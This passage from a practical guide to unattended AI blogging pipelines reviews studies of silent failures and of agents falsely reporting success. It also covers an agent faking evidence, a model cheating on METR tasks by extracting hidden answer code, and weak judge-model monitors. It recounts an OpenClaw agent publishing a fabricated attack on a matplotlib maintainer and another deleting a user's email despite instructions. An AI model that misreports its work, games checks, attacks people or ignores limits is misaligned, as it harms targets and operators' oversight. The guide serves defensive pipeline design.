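| Returns exit code 1 | Logs `exit=1 agent failed` and publishes nothing |
| Writes nothing and returns 0 | Logs `exit=65 agent ended without a post` |
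| Writes half a sentence and returns 0 | Publishes it and logs `exit=0 pushed` |

After adding a stronger check of the text, the operator should run the same fake again, because a check that has only been run on good posts may be as empty as Wu's 67. The operator should also confirm that the failure message reaches a person.

### How far Wu's numbers apply

The study covers eight weeks of one computer system run by one person with Claude's help. Wu says the mechanisms probably occur in other scheduled agents, but that their frequencies may differ. The 70%, for instance, may partly reflect an unusually attentive user.

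The people who built and repaired the system also decided what caused each incident. Nobody else classified the incidents, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. The sample also leaves out any failures that were still undiscovered on 2 June, and these could have lasted longer than 60 days.

Wu discloses that Claude helped write both the investigations and the paper, and points readers to the public repository, where they can check the counts. One part of the system is available separately as *openclaw-ontology-engine*, and its description lists the same totals of 90 governance rules, 23 general rules and 14 scanners. This confirms the software exists, but not that each incident had the cause Wu assigned to it.

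None of these numbers is a failure rate for Claude Code, because Claude did the engineering while the scheduled jobs ran mainly on other companies' models. Wu also doesn't say how many runs went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate for any model from the 22 incidents.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks, or about 17%. The paper is about security, though, and its silent failures were mainly code that passed its tests but still had a security problem. The percentage therefore can't fill the gap in Wu's study, and it is a poor guide to how often a scheduled post goes missing.

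### Whether agents fall into disorder by themselves

Wu traces each failure to something specific, such as a missing line in cron or a log message on the wrong channel. Another paper from June 2026, by Dexing Liu, argues that silent failures come from the nature of language-model agents and that people wrongly blame them on bugs. Liu calls this the Entropy Principle. It holds that, without fixed outside controls, disorder in an agent system grows exponentially as the system is used, even if nobody changes anything:

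S(t) = S₀ × e^(αt)

S is the amount of disorder, S₀ is its starting value, t is the number of rounds of interaction, and α sets the speed of growth. Liu estimates α at 0.0046, so disorder doubles about every 150 rounds and is ten times as high after 500. If that were true of a publishing agent, it would get steadily worse even with perfect code.

The formula conflicts with Liu's own definition of disorder. S is a weighted average of three shares: the information lost between agents, the errors in tasks, and the inconsistency between sessions. None of these can exceed 1, so S can't either. Under the formula, a system that started at 0.1 would reach 1 after about 500 rounds and be near 10 after 1,000. At best, exponential growth could describe an early stage.

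Liu reports more than 40,000 trials, but they mostly compare systems with and without Liu's protective software. They don't follow a system as it ages. One set of tests measured how much information survived when agents passed it to each other. In one scenario, 87.40% survived in a series of about 3,000 trials and 87.36% in a series of about 10,000. In the other two scenarios, the figure changed by less than a percentage point, and in one of them it rose.

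These tests can't show any effect of age if each trial started afresh. If the trials built on one another, the formula predicts an enormous change, because Liu ran each arrangement 1,667 times at the larger scale, enough to multiply S by more than 2,000. But the information lost stayed almost the same.

Other results have simpler explanations. When ten processes wrote to the same data at once without protection, about 98% of the results were corrupted. A lock prevents this kind of collision, which can happen on a system's first day. When some processes read while others wrote, corruption fell from 34% with two processes to 7% with ten, although Liu argues that more complex systems become disordered faster. Unprotected systems also failed every attempt to undo an interrupted task, as one would expect if they had no working way to do so.

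Liu reports that an exponential curve fits the growth of disorder well. But the results include no measurements of consistency between sessions, one of the three parts of S. The paper also gives α as 0.0046 in the text but 0.040 for the unprotected system in a graph. At 0.040, disorder would double every 17 rounds. Liu says that failures appeared after three or four weeks of real use, and leaves detailed production figures to later work.

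An earlier paper by the same author fits Wu's approach better. *Channel Fracture* (Liu, 2026) describes a scheduled job in the Hermes Agent framework that was supposed to save a report format in another agent's memory. It couldn't, because the framework's programmers had turned memory off for all scheduled jobs with the setting `skip_memory=True`. A second piece of code then left the memory tools out of the agent's list. The job would have failed on every run, starting with the first, so the failure wasn't gradual.

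The failure wasn't entirely silent either, since the job's output showed that the memory tool was disabled. Liu also reports that a 12-part checklist passed while the other agent's memory was still empty, even though one part was supposed to confirm that the agent could read the new information. That resembles Wu's 67 checks more than it resembles entropy.

*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026), a later version of the argument, makes the evidence look larger. It cites about 100,000 experiments in which "channel fracture" rates reached 69% to 98% without protection. That range closely matches the corruption rates that Liu's other papers report for simultaneous writing, so it probably doesn't mean that 69% to 98% of scheduled jobs fail to deliver.

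*Agent Drift* (2026) also predicts that agents get worse with use, with the first detectable change after a median of 73 interactions. It bases this on 847 simulated workflows. A simulation can show what would happen if agents drifted in a certain way, but not that real agents do.

Wu's study can't rule out drift, because it includes only incidents whose causes Wu believed had been found. A slow decline with no identifiable cause would be left out. Wu does report that silent failures appeared at a roughly constant rate over the eight weeks, which is hard to reconcile with exponential growth, but the system and its defences were changing throughout.

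Agents can get worse over time for ordinary reasons. A long conversation fills the context window, a mistake in a notes file misleads every later run, or a provider replaces a model without the operator changing anything. A daily blog that starts each run with an empty conversation avoids the first problem but not the other two. In each case the operator can examine a file, a setting or a model version, but might not think to if they blame the decline on entropy.

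Liu recommends using a separate program to block actions that can't be undone, rather than relying on an instruction in the agent's memory. This recommendation makes sense even without the theory. The example wrapper's check for today's post works this way.

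## Experiments on agents that report success after failing

Researchers who test agents on benchmarks count the successful runs too, unlike Wu and most of the other operators. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring each result, so researchers can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

The model writes an agent's closing message from the same record it used while working, and the harness passes the message on unchecked. If the model mistook a failed upload for a successful one, the report will probably repeat the mistake. Training may add to the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the later stages of training reward work that looks finished without reliably distinguishing it from work that is. The study didn't test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its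 own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

An agent's closing messages can be right on most days and still reveal few of its failures. Suppose a blogging agent publishes its post on 90% of days, a figure invented for this example, and reports success on all of them. Suppose it also reports success on three-quarters of the days when it fails, which is close to a rate measured in an experiment. Over a year it would report success about 356 times, and 92% of those reports would be true, but the operator would hear about only nine of the roughly 36 missing posts.

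### False success on two benchmarks

Advani measured false success in recorded runs from two benchmarks. One, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with a program playing the customer. It compares the final state of the system with the state the task required. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for phrases that claimed a completed action or admitted a problem. Human readers agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

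About 36% of the failed runs were false successes, 44% were honest failures and the rest were unclear. False successes made up about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models between 30% and 35%.

False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims. But only the telecoms tasks had it, so something else about them could explain the difference.

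In the other benchmark, AppWorld, a coding agent finishes each personal-app task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani found a false-success rate of 75.8% here, but that figure covers only some of the runs:

- AppWorld's published results contain 8,190 runs from four agent designs.
- Two of the designs always write "success" when they finish. Advani excluded them because their status doesn't reflect any judgment of the work.
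- Advani also excluded runs that stopped without writing a status.
- That left 1,879 failed runs. The agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of them and "fail" in 454.

1,425 ÷ 1,879 ≈ 75.8%

So when an agent with one of these two designs failed and gave a verdict on its own work, it wrongly reported success about three-quarters of the time. This figure is not the share of all runs that failed, or the share of reported successes that were false. Calculating the latter would require the number of true successes, which can't be determined from the 1,879 runs.

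False success was most common on the easiest tasks, where it accounted for 88% of failures, compared with 70% on the hardest. Typically, the agent made several requests to read data, changed nothing, and wrote "success". A blogging agent that read its notes and looked at the site, but never uploaded a post, would make much the same mistake. The models tested on AppWorld included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, which are several generations old, so the 75.8% is not an estimate for a current agent.

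### False reports from newer agents

Newer models also report success after failing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave coding agents long programming projects in which each step built on their earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of the steps, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 51% and Grok 4.7 failed 86%. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, so the agents usually stopped because they judged the work complete. In many failed sessions, the agent had seen evidence of the fault but explained it away or stopped anyway.

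In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex controlled robots, and in most of their failed attempts they claimed to have completed the task. In one comparison, telling the agent which of its actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts with such claims only slightly, from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but didn't help the agent complete more tasks.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) applied a stricter measure to command-line coding agents, counting failed runs in which the agent backed its claim of success with fake evidence. The fabrication began when the run could no longer be saved, so it was a response to the failure and not its cause.

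Two other studies tested agents in more difficult environments. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tampered with the websites agents were using. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received a forged status code of 200, and declared the task finished without checking the order. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave 16 models ordinary tasks and versions with added hazards, such as faults. The six models with the lowest false-success rates on the ordinary tasks had the six largest increases when hazards were added, although they also had the most room to get worse. An operator may therefore learn little from a clean trial run about how accurately an agent will report its results when something goes wrong.

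The rates in these studies have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Agents | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 | Failed runs that claimed success | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Four older models | Failed runs with a status, in two designs | 75.8% |
| *Failure as a Process* | Command-line coding agents | Failed runs with faked evidence of success | 26% |
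| *RUIBench* | Claude Code and Codex | Failed robot tasks that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% and 70.9% |
| *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* | Six text-based browser agents | Claims of completion that were false, on altered websites | 54% to 85% |
| *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* | 16 models | All runs that overclaimed | 27.4% on ordinary tasks, 61.4% with combined hazards |

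The browser study comes closest to measuring how often a claim of completion is false, which is what an operator wants to know. But it used websites altered to make the tasks harder, so its rates would be too high for a pipeline that normally works. These experiments show that false reports occur in many settings, including with current models, but none of them had an agent publish a daily article, so they don't provide a rate for a blog.

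### Asking another model to check the transcript

An operator could have a second model read each transcript and decide whether the run succeeded. Advani tried this on tau2-bench with five judge models and several prompts, and scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, didn't improve the score.

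Advani traces this to confident wording. The judges rated runs whose messages claimed success as more complete than runs that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

In AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, with no closing message to mislead them. They took longer and more complex sequences as a sign of completion. Their best score was 0.54, even with a reminder that reading data alone can't complete a task that requires a change. This was a different test, because the judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures and saw no real successes.

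Newer models also had trouble judging whether a run had failed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 600 programming runs, of which 306 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed.

The commonly used F1 score combines these two kinds of error, and is high only if a judge catches most failures and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 on the programming runs, at 69.9%. A rule that called every run a failure would have scored about 67.5%. On another 721 runs by agents working in a Linux terminal, the best judge scored 88.2%, and the same rule would have scored 85.7%. Scores were higher on the terminal runs mostly because a larger share of them had failed.

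A judge may do better if it looks at the result instead of the agent's account. *RUIBench* gave a fresh model only the final images that the agent had already received. The model recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These figures don't account for false alarms, so a judge that rejected every claim would score 100%. Still, they suggest that the images often contained the evidence and the agent failed to use it. For a blog, the corresponding evidence is the public page.

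Advani also built a simpler detector that looks for words typical of false successes. When it flagged a tenth of the tau2-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the runs it flagged were not false successes. It worked much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on shop tasks, or the reverse. Adapting it to a new setting took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. The imaginary blog with about 27 false successes a year would need nearly two years to collect 50, and its operator would have to find them all without the detector.

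### Mistakes that tests catch and agents miss

Rahman and colleagues also studied how failures develop within a run, using 2,518 runs of programming, terminal work and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and took it off course. After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never solved the task. In about 84% of the failed programming and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so someone who read only the end of the log would have seen nothing wrong.

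The programming agents often recovered without noticing what had gone wrong. When reasoning, they overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. The 72% appears to cover only runs that contained a mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute the recoveries to feedback from programming tools. If the agent breaks something, a test fails or the program prints an error, and the agent then works on that error even if it never realizes which earlier step caused it.

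Agents doing terminal work usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Within each kind of work, noticing the mistake made little difference. A separate breakdown of the programming runs gives a 76% recovery rate whether or not the agent noticed. For terminal work, the rate was 18% when the agent noticed and 16% when it didn't. This is consistent with the tests causing most of the recoveries, but the researchers didn't try removing the tests, and the two kinds of work differ in other ways. They also relied on language models to judge whether an agent had noticed its mistake, and they call these comparisons "directional". The programming and terminal agents used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

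An article has few automatic checks comparable to software tests. A badly formatted file may stop the site from building, and git reports an error if it can't push, but no program reports an error when a paragraph uses last week's figures or describes a feature that doesn't exist. In this respect, writing is closer to the study's open-ended scientific tasks, which often had no automatic check. Rahman and colleagues found agents faking success mostly in tasks of that kind, for example by submitting placeholder work or simulating a finished run.

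An operator can add automatic checks, but each covers only what somebody thought to test. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every test the model could see but sized floated elements (boxes that text flows around) incorrectly. Only two of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* describes a more serious case, in which an agent had to repair a program that let outsiders run commands on the computer. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless input.

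In 48.2% of the silent failures that the security study confirmed, the agent had left out a necessary protection. A blog post can similarly pass every check but lack the correction its owner asked for. All the agents tested used GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, so the study's numbers don't describe current agents.

### When a service returns a plausible wrong answer

The agent may also be working from a false result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied services that ignore part of a request but return the success code 200 and a believable answer. They sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a misspelled filter name, to 15 public research APIs, and 11 failed this way at least once. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

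In the main experiment, agents had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The researchers introduced faults that made the catalogue return wrong counts. Seven openly available models gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of these runs. Warning the agent that a result had failed a check lowered the rate only to 70.1%.

The agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents hadn't simply missed it. In a separate setup, a judge model saw the evidence and advised the agent. When the judge flagged a count as suspect, the agent still reported it 77.4% of the time.

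Telling the agents they could answer "cannot be determined" helped more. Together with the warning, it reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When there was no evidence of a fault, a similar instruction made almost no difference.

The evidence came from a simple consistency test. The number of items that meet a condition, plus the number that don't, must equal the total. For example, suppose a blog has 200 posts and 30 of them have the tag "release":

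30 with the tag + 170 without it = 200 posts

Now suppose the agent calls the filter `tags` when the API expects `tag`, and the API ignores the unknown name. Both filtered requests return all 200 posts:

200 + 200 = 400, but the total is 200

The test fails, so at least one of the three counts must be wrong. If a request has several conditions, the test removes one at a time and keeps the others fixed. It assumes that every item either meets a condition or doesn't, so missing data can make the result unreliable, as can changes to the collection between requests.

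SilentGuard, the researchers' system, runs this test in the harness, so the agent no longer decides whether to trust a suspect count. If a count fails, the harness repeats the request once. If the count fails again, the harness hides the number from the agent and rejects any final answer that hasn't passed the test.

| Runs with a fault | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
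| Warning, with permission not to answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

SilentGuard achieved its 1.7% error rate by declining to answer in 95.8% of the faulty runs. On fault-free runs, agents were correct 84.9% of the time with or without it. Dip and colleagues also calculated that if a quarter of runs had faults, agents without SilentGuard would answer 90% of the tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. Out of 100 tasks, SilentGuard would reduce the number of wrong answers from about 22 to about two, but agents would give 23 fewer answers in total.

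The test can't detect a fault that affects all three counts consistently, so the stale list that Unmanned Ops described could pass it. If today's post is live but missing from the list, the list might show 0 posts from today, 200 from earlier days and 200 in total. The sum is correct, but the agent would wrongly conclude that it hadn't published. On six new types of fault, some of which the test couldn't detect, SilentGuard left 24.5% of the answers wrong. An alternative that tried to repair the counts returned 49 wrong ones marked as verified, which resembles the fail-plausible output in Wu's system.

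Among the recent models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer in 89.4% of the faulty runs without protection, more than the average for the seven open models. A warning alone reduced its rate to 11.3%, but even with the warning, two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were still at 53.9% and 63.2%. SilentGuard reduced all three to 1.4% or below. The researchers ran these tests on a company's internal platform and can't release the logs, so others can't check the counts.

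The experiments tested agents that read data, but publishing requires writing it. A similar fault could occur if a blogging platform ignored a misspelled "publish" setting, saved the post as a draft and returned a 200 success status. Dip and colleagues suggest reading back what the agent has written, but didn't test this. On nine real APIs with slightly wrong documentation, they found that a simple check of request names against the API's published list reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, about the same as the full SilentGuard.

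Sending each request twice is a poor substitute. It helped with brief faults on another benchmark, but it repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every day

A model that can do a difficult task once may not do it reliably. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization estimates how long each task takes a person, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results.

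A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, can be much shorter at 80% than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, less than a fifth as long. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for a daily blog, which would miss 73 posts a year.

If the odds of success depend on the logarithm of task length, extending the curve through those two points would put GPT-5's horizon at just under four minutes for 95% reliability and about half a minute for 99%. METR didn't publish these rough estimates, and a curve fitted mainly to harder tasks may be wrong at such extremes.

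Later models can do much longer tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide partly because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, and had timed people on only five (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

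In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated. A model that cheats on an automatic check can appear to have completed the task, so a passed check isn't proof that it did.

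Real work may also be harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A daily article has a clear deadline, but people may disagree about whether it is good.

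Neither horizon can therefore be converted into a publishing rate. An operator's own records are more relevant, but demonstrating high reliability takes a long time. If the chance of failure is the same each day and the days are independent, 30 successful posts in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 consecutive successes, each confirmed by something other than the agent's closing message.

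## Runs that finish and publish the wrong thing

Checking the public page can confirm that a post was published, but not that its content was fit to publish. In the two cases below, the pipeline worked but published something it shouldn't have. One involved careless articles on a developer's own profile, and the other an attack on a stranger.

### Twelve articles that nobody had checked

Echo is an agent that runs on its operator's computer. Every Tuesday, a timer started a local model that wrote an article, and another program published it on Dev.to. The operator had not read the articles carefully. When the operator later went through all 12 on the profile, they took down four and repaired four.

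| Fault | Articles | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened with a note about refining the text after feedback | 1, removed | A search for stock phrases |
| Stopped in the middle of a function, at the word `return` | 1, removed | A test of the ending |
| Showed the ID of the operator's trading account | 1, removed | A search for the operator's own identifiers |
| Included sample code with an invented web address | 1, removed | A reader who knew the service, or a test request |
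| Contained output from the operator's terminal | 1, repaired | A search for the shell prompt |
| Had unfilled placeholders for affiliate links | 2, repaired | A search for the placeholder's label |
| Told readers to run `gollem` when the real command is `yagna` | 1, repaired | A reader who knew the software, or a trial of the command |

By this count, fixed rules could have stopped six of the eight faulty articles. Six is a high estimate, because it is easy to write a rule for a fault you have already seen. Wu's checks were also much better at blocking old failures than at predicting new ones.

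No rule about form would have caught the invented address or the wrong command, the faults most likely to waste a reader's time. A program could test each command in a post, but it would need the right software installed, and running commands from an article nobody has read is risky.

The operator was partly to blame, having accidentally pasted the terminal output into the article while building something. The article was the profile's most-read, with 304 views. The exposed account was for paper trading, which uses pretend money, so the harm was probably small, but the same code block could have contained a working key.

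These illustrative rules fit into the example wrapper between steps 6 and 7.

```bash
hold() { cp "$post" "$run.held.md"; finish 76 "post held: $1"; }
private="$HOME/.config/private-strings.txt"

[ -s "$private" ] || hold "no list of private strings"
grep -qFf "$private" "$post" && hold "private string"
grep -qE '\[AFF:|TODO|TBD' "$post" && hold "unfilled placeholder"
grep -qE '[[:alnum:]_-]+@[[:alnum:]_.-]+:[^ ]*[$#] ' "$post" &&
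  hold "terminal prompt"
head -n 10 "$post" | grep -qi 'your feedback' && hold "note to an editor"
[ $(( $(grep -cE '^`{3}' "$post") % 2 )) -eq 0 ] ||
  hold "unclosed code block"
grep . "$post" | tail -n 1 | grep -qE '[.!?)"`]$' ||
  hold "unfinished ending"
```

The list of private strings has one item per line, such as an account number or a home address. If the list is missing, the script holds the post. Without that check, `grep` would return an error and the script would continue as if the post contained no private strings.

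When a rule holds back the 05:00 post, the 05:30 run writes a new one. In the version that divides the work into parts, the script must then delete `edit.md`, or the 05:30 run would submit the same text again.

Rules like these also stop good posts. An article about TODO comments in code would fail the placeholder test however well it was written. On a daily blog, a rule that wrongly held one post in 100 could hold back up to four good posts a year.

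### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes a much worse result. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, he closed a proposed code change from MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent with its own GitHub account and blog. Matplotlib requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the change. Shambaugh had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

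According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, the agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote an article about him, committed it to git and pushed it to GitHub Pages. It posted the link in a comment on the closed request. The link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) also describes the closed request and the reply with its link. All six stages of the publishing run had worked.

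The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The article mainly complained that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from him but rejected the agent's 36% speedup. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

The agent soon published an apology. heise online's *WTF* quotes it as admitting that it had "crossed a line" and promising to read project guidelines more carefully. The agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

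### How independently the agent acted

The articles, comments and code request were all public, and GitHub recorded when the agent was active. From those records, Shambaugh found 59 hours of unbroken activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack article appeared eight hours in. No person works at regular intervals for 59 hours, so a program was almost certainly running. The activity pattern doesn't show who chose the article's subject, because the operator could have ordered it in a short message without disturbing the pattern.

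The rest relies largely on an anonymous statement from the person who ran the agent. Shambaugh quotes it in a later post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment and said they had told the agent to fix scientific software, blog often about its work, and set up its own cron reminders for nearly everything. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

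The operator says they didn't order the attack or review it before the agent published it. After the agent reported negative reactions, they told it only to "act more professional". They left the agent running for six days after the attack, and Shambaugh says the operator didn't explain why.

The operator's statement is the main evidence that nobody directed the agent, but one line of it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, and Shambaugh reads it that way, though the wording still leaves some doubt.

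The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and not to "be an asshole", but the last instruction didn't prevent the article. The agent had published most of the same file on its blog, but the operator could post there too, so the match doesn't independently confirm the operator's copy. The file also doesn't show who wrote each line, since the agent was free to edit it.

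Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He is well informed, but these are one person's estimates. Daniel Feenberg, in a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argues that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to "the alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

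Even the apology doesn't settle whether anyone was monitoring the agent. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* takes it as a sign that somebody was, but Shambaugh thinks a person who was paying attention would also have taken the attack down.

Whether the operator ordered the attack matters less for setting up a pipeline than for assigning blame. According to the operator, the agent had permission to publish about other people, and nobody read its posts first. If the operator did order the attack, the agent carried it out under the same arrangement.

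### Publishing at once, after checks or after approval

Publishing immediately is the simplest design, and a post never has to wait for a person. It makes sense when mistakes do little harm and mainly affect the owner, as with a daily log of changes to a hobby project. Echo's operator chose the same design for technical instructions, where mistakes also affect readers.

Automatic checks take seconds and can run at any hour. They would have stopped most of Echo's faulty articles, but probably not the attack on Shambaugh, which was finished and properly formatted. A rule against GitHub usernames would have caught that article because it included his, but the same accusations without the username would have passed. Checks on form also can't detect a report fabricated from error messages, like the one Wu's system sent.

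A check also has to run where the agent can't bypass it. MJ Rathbun ran `git push` itself, so it could have skipped a checking script on the same machine. In the example, the wrapper runs the push instead.

The third design saves a draft and waits for a person, which is what Echo's operator adopted after the audit. It is the only one of the three that can catch a wrong command or an unfair accusation, provided the reviewer knows the subject. The example needs two changes:

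```bash
# Step 4, after the check for a published post
git ls-remote --exit-code origin "refs/heads/draft/$day" > /dev/null &&
  finish 0 "draft already waiting"

# Step 7, in place of the push to main
timeout 2m git push -q origin "HEAD:refs/heads/draft/$day"
```

The post stays off the site until the owner merges the branch into main. In a cloud task, the default `claude/` branch keeps the post off the site in the same way. The owner should also use GitHub's branch rules to stop the server's account from pushing to main.

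Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw user who told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete their email. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

Approving a daily blog's posts takes about 61 hours a year, at the ten minutes an article that Chedal budgets. It also gives the earlier six-stage model a seventh stage that can fail. If the owner didn't answer in time on one day in 20, missing posts would rise from about 21 a year to about 39. One Unmanned Ops run gave up after its request went unanswered, and MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask.

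Waiting drafts can also interfere with one another. The next run reads a topic list that doesn't yet include the waiting draft, so it may repeat the subject, as with unmerged `claude/` branches. Both drafts add a line at the end of that list, so git will probably report a conflict when the owner merges the second.

If the agent writes each post a day early, the owner has 24 hours to respond, but the news is slightly older. If the owner doesn't respond, the agent can publish a spare article approved in advance. The owner could instead let the agent publish any unanswered draft that passes the automatic checks, but then no person would review the draft on days when the owner is too busy.

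Having a person in the process doesn't guarantee a careful reading either. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted that they came from AI, and its senior AI reporter took responsibility. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot invented them because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI programs. The quotations were plausible, so a reviewer would have had to compare them with his post to find the error.

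The 06:00 job could publish routine notes on the owner's work once they pass the checks, and save a post as a draft if it discusses another person or gives readers commands to run. A simple rule can find most code blocks but will miss some mentions of people. If the blog often covers other people, requiring approval for every post is safer, because a late article does less damage than a false accusation.

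### Correcting or removing a post

Reports conflict on whether the attack post stayed online. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* says that it later came down. Shambaugh writes that it stayed up after the apology, and Financial Express also says it was still online. Particle.news' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot’s Public Attack*, a summary of other coverage, says that the page was gone but the git commit was still accessible.

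When a site is built from git, deleting a file removes it from the newest version of the project, but earlier versions keep the full text. An owner who finds a password or key in a published post should therefore replace that credential before editing the page.

Copies on other people's sites are harder to deal with. Ars Technica withdrew Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, but Shambaugh linked to an archived version, and a personal website hosts a copy. A pipeline that copies posts to Dev.to and Hashnode needs to record the address of each copy so that the owner can correct them all.

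The injured person may not want the material removed, either. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. He also asked Ars Technica to restore its article and include the reason for retracting it, because some readers thought the retraction meant the whole story was false.

A correction at the top of the original page reaches people who find it through search, whereas a separate apology may not. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog.

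Deleting a post can make the example pipeline publish it again. If the owner removes today's file from main before 05:30, the second run finds no post and starts over. In the divided version, that run would find the saved `edit.md` and republish the same text. The owner should first turn off the schedule, then replace the post with a short correction under the same filename, which the wrapper will count as today's post.

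All of this depends on someone being able to reach the owner. Shambaugh had to publicly ask whoever ran MJ Rathbun to come forward, and the agent kept working in the meantime. An unattended blog should display a contact address that a person monitors.

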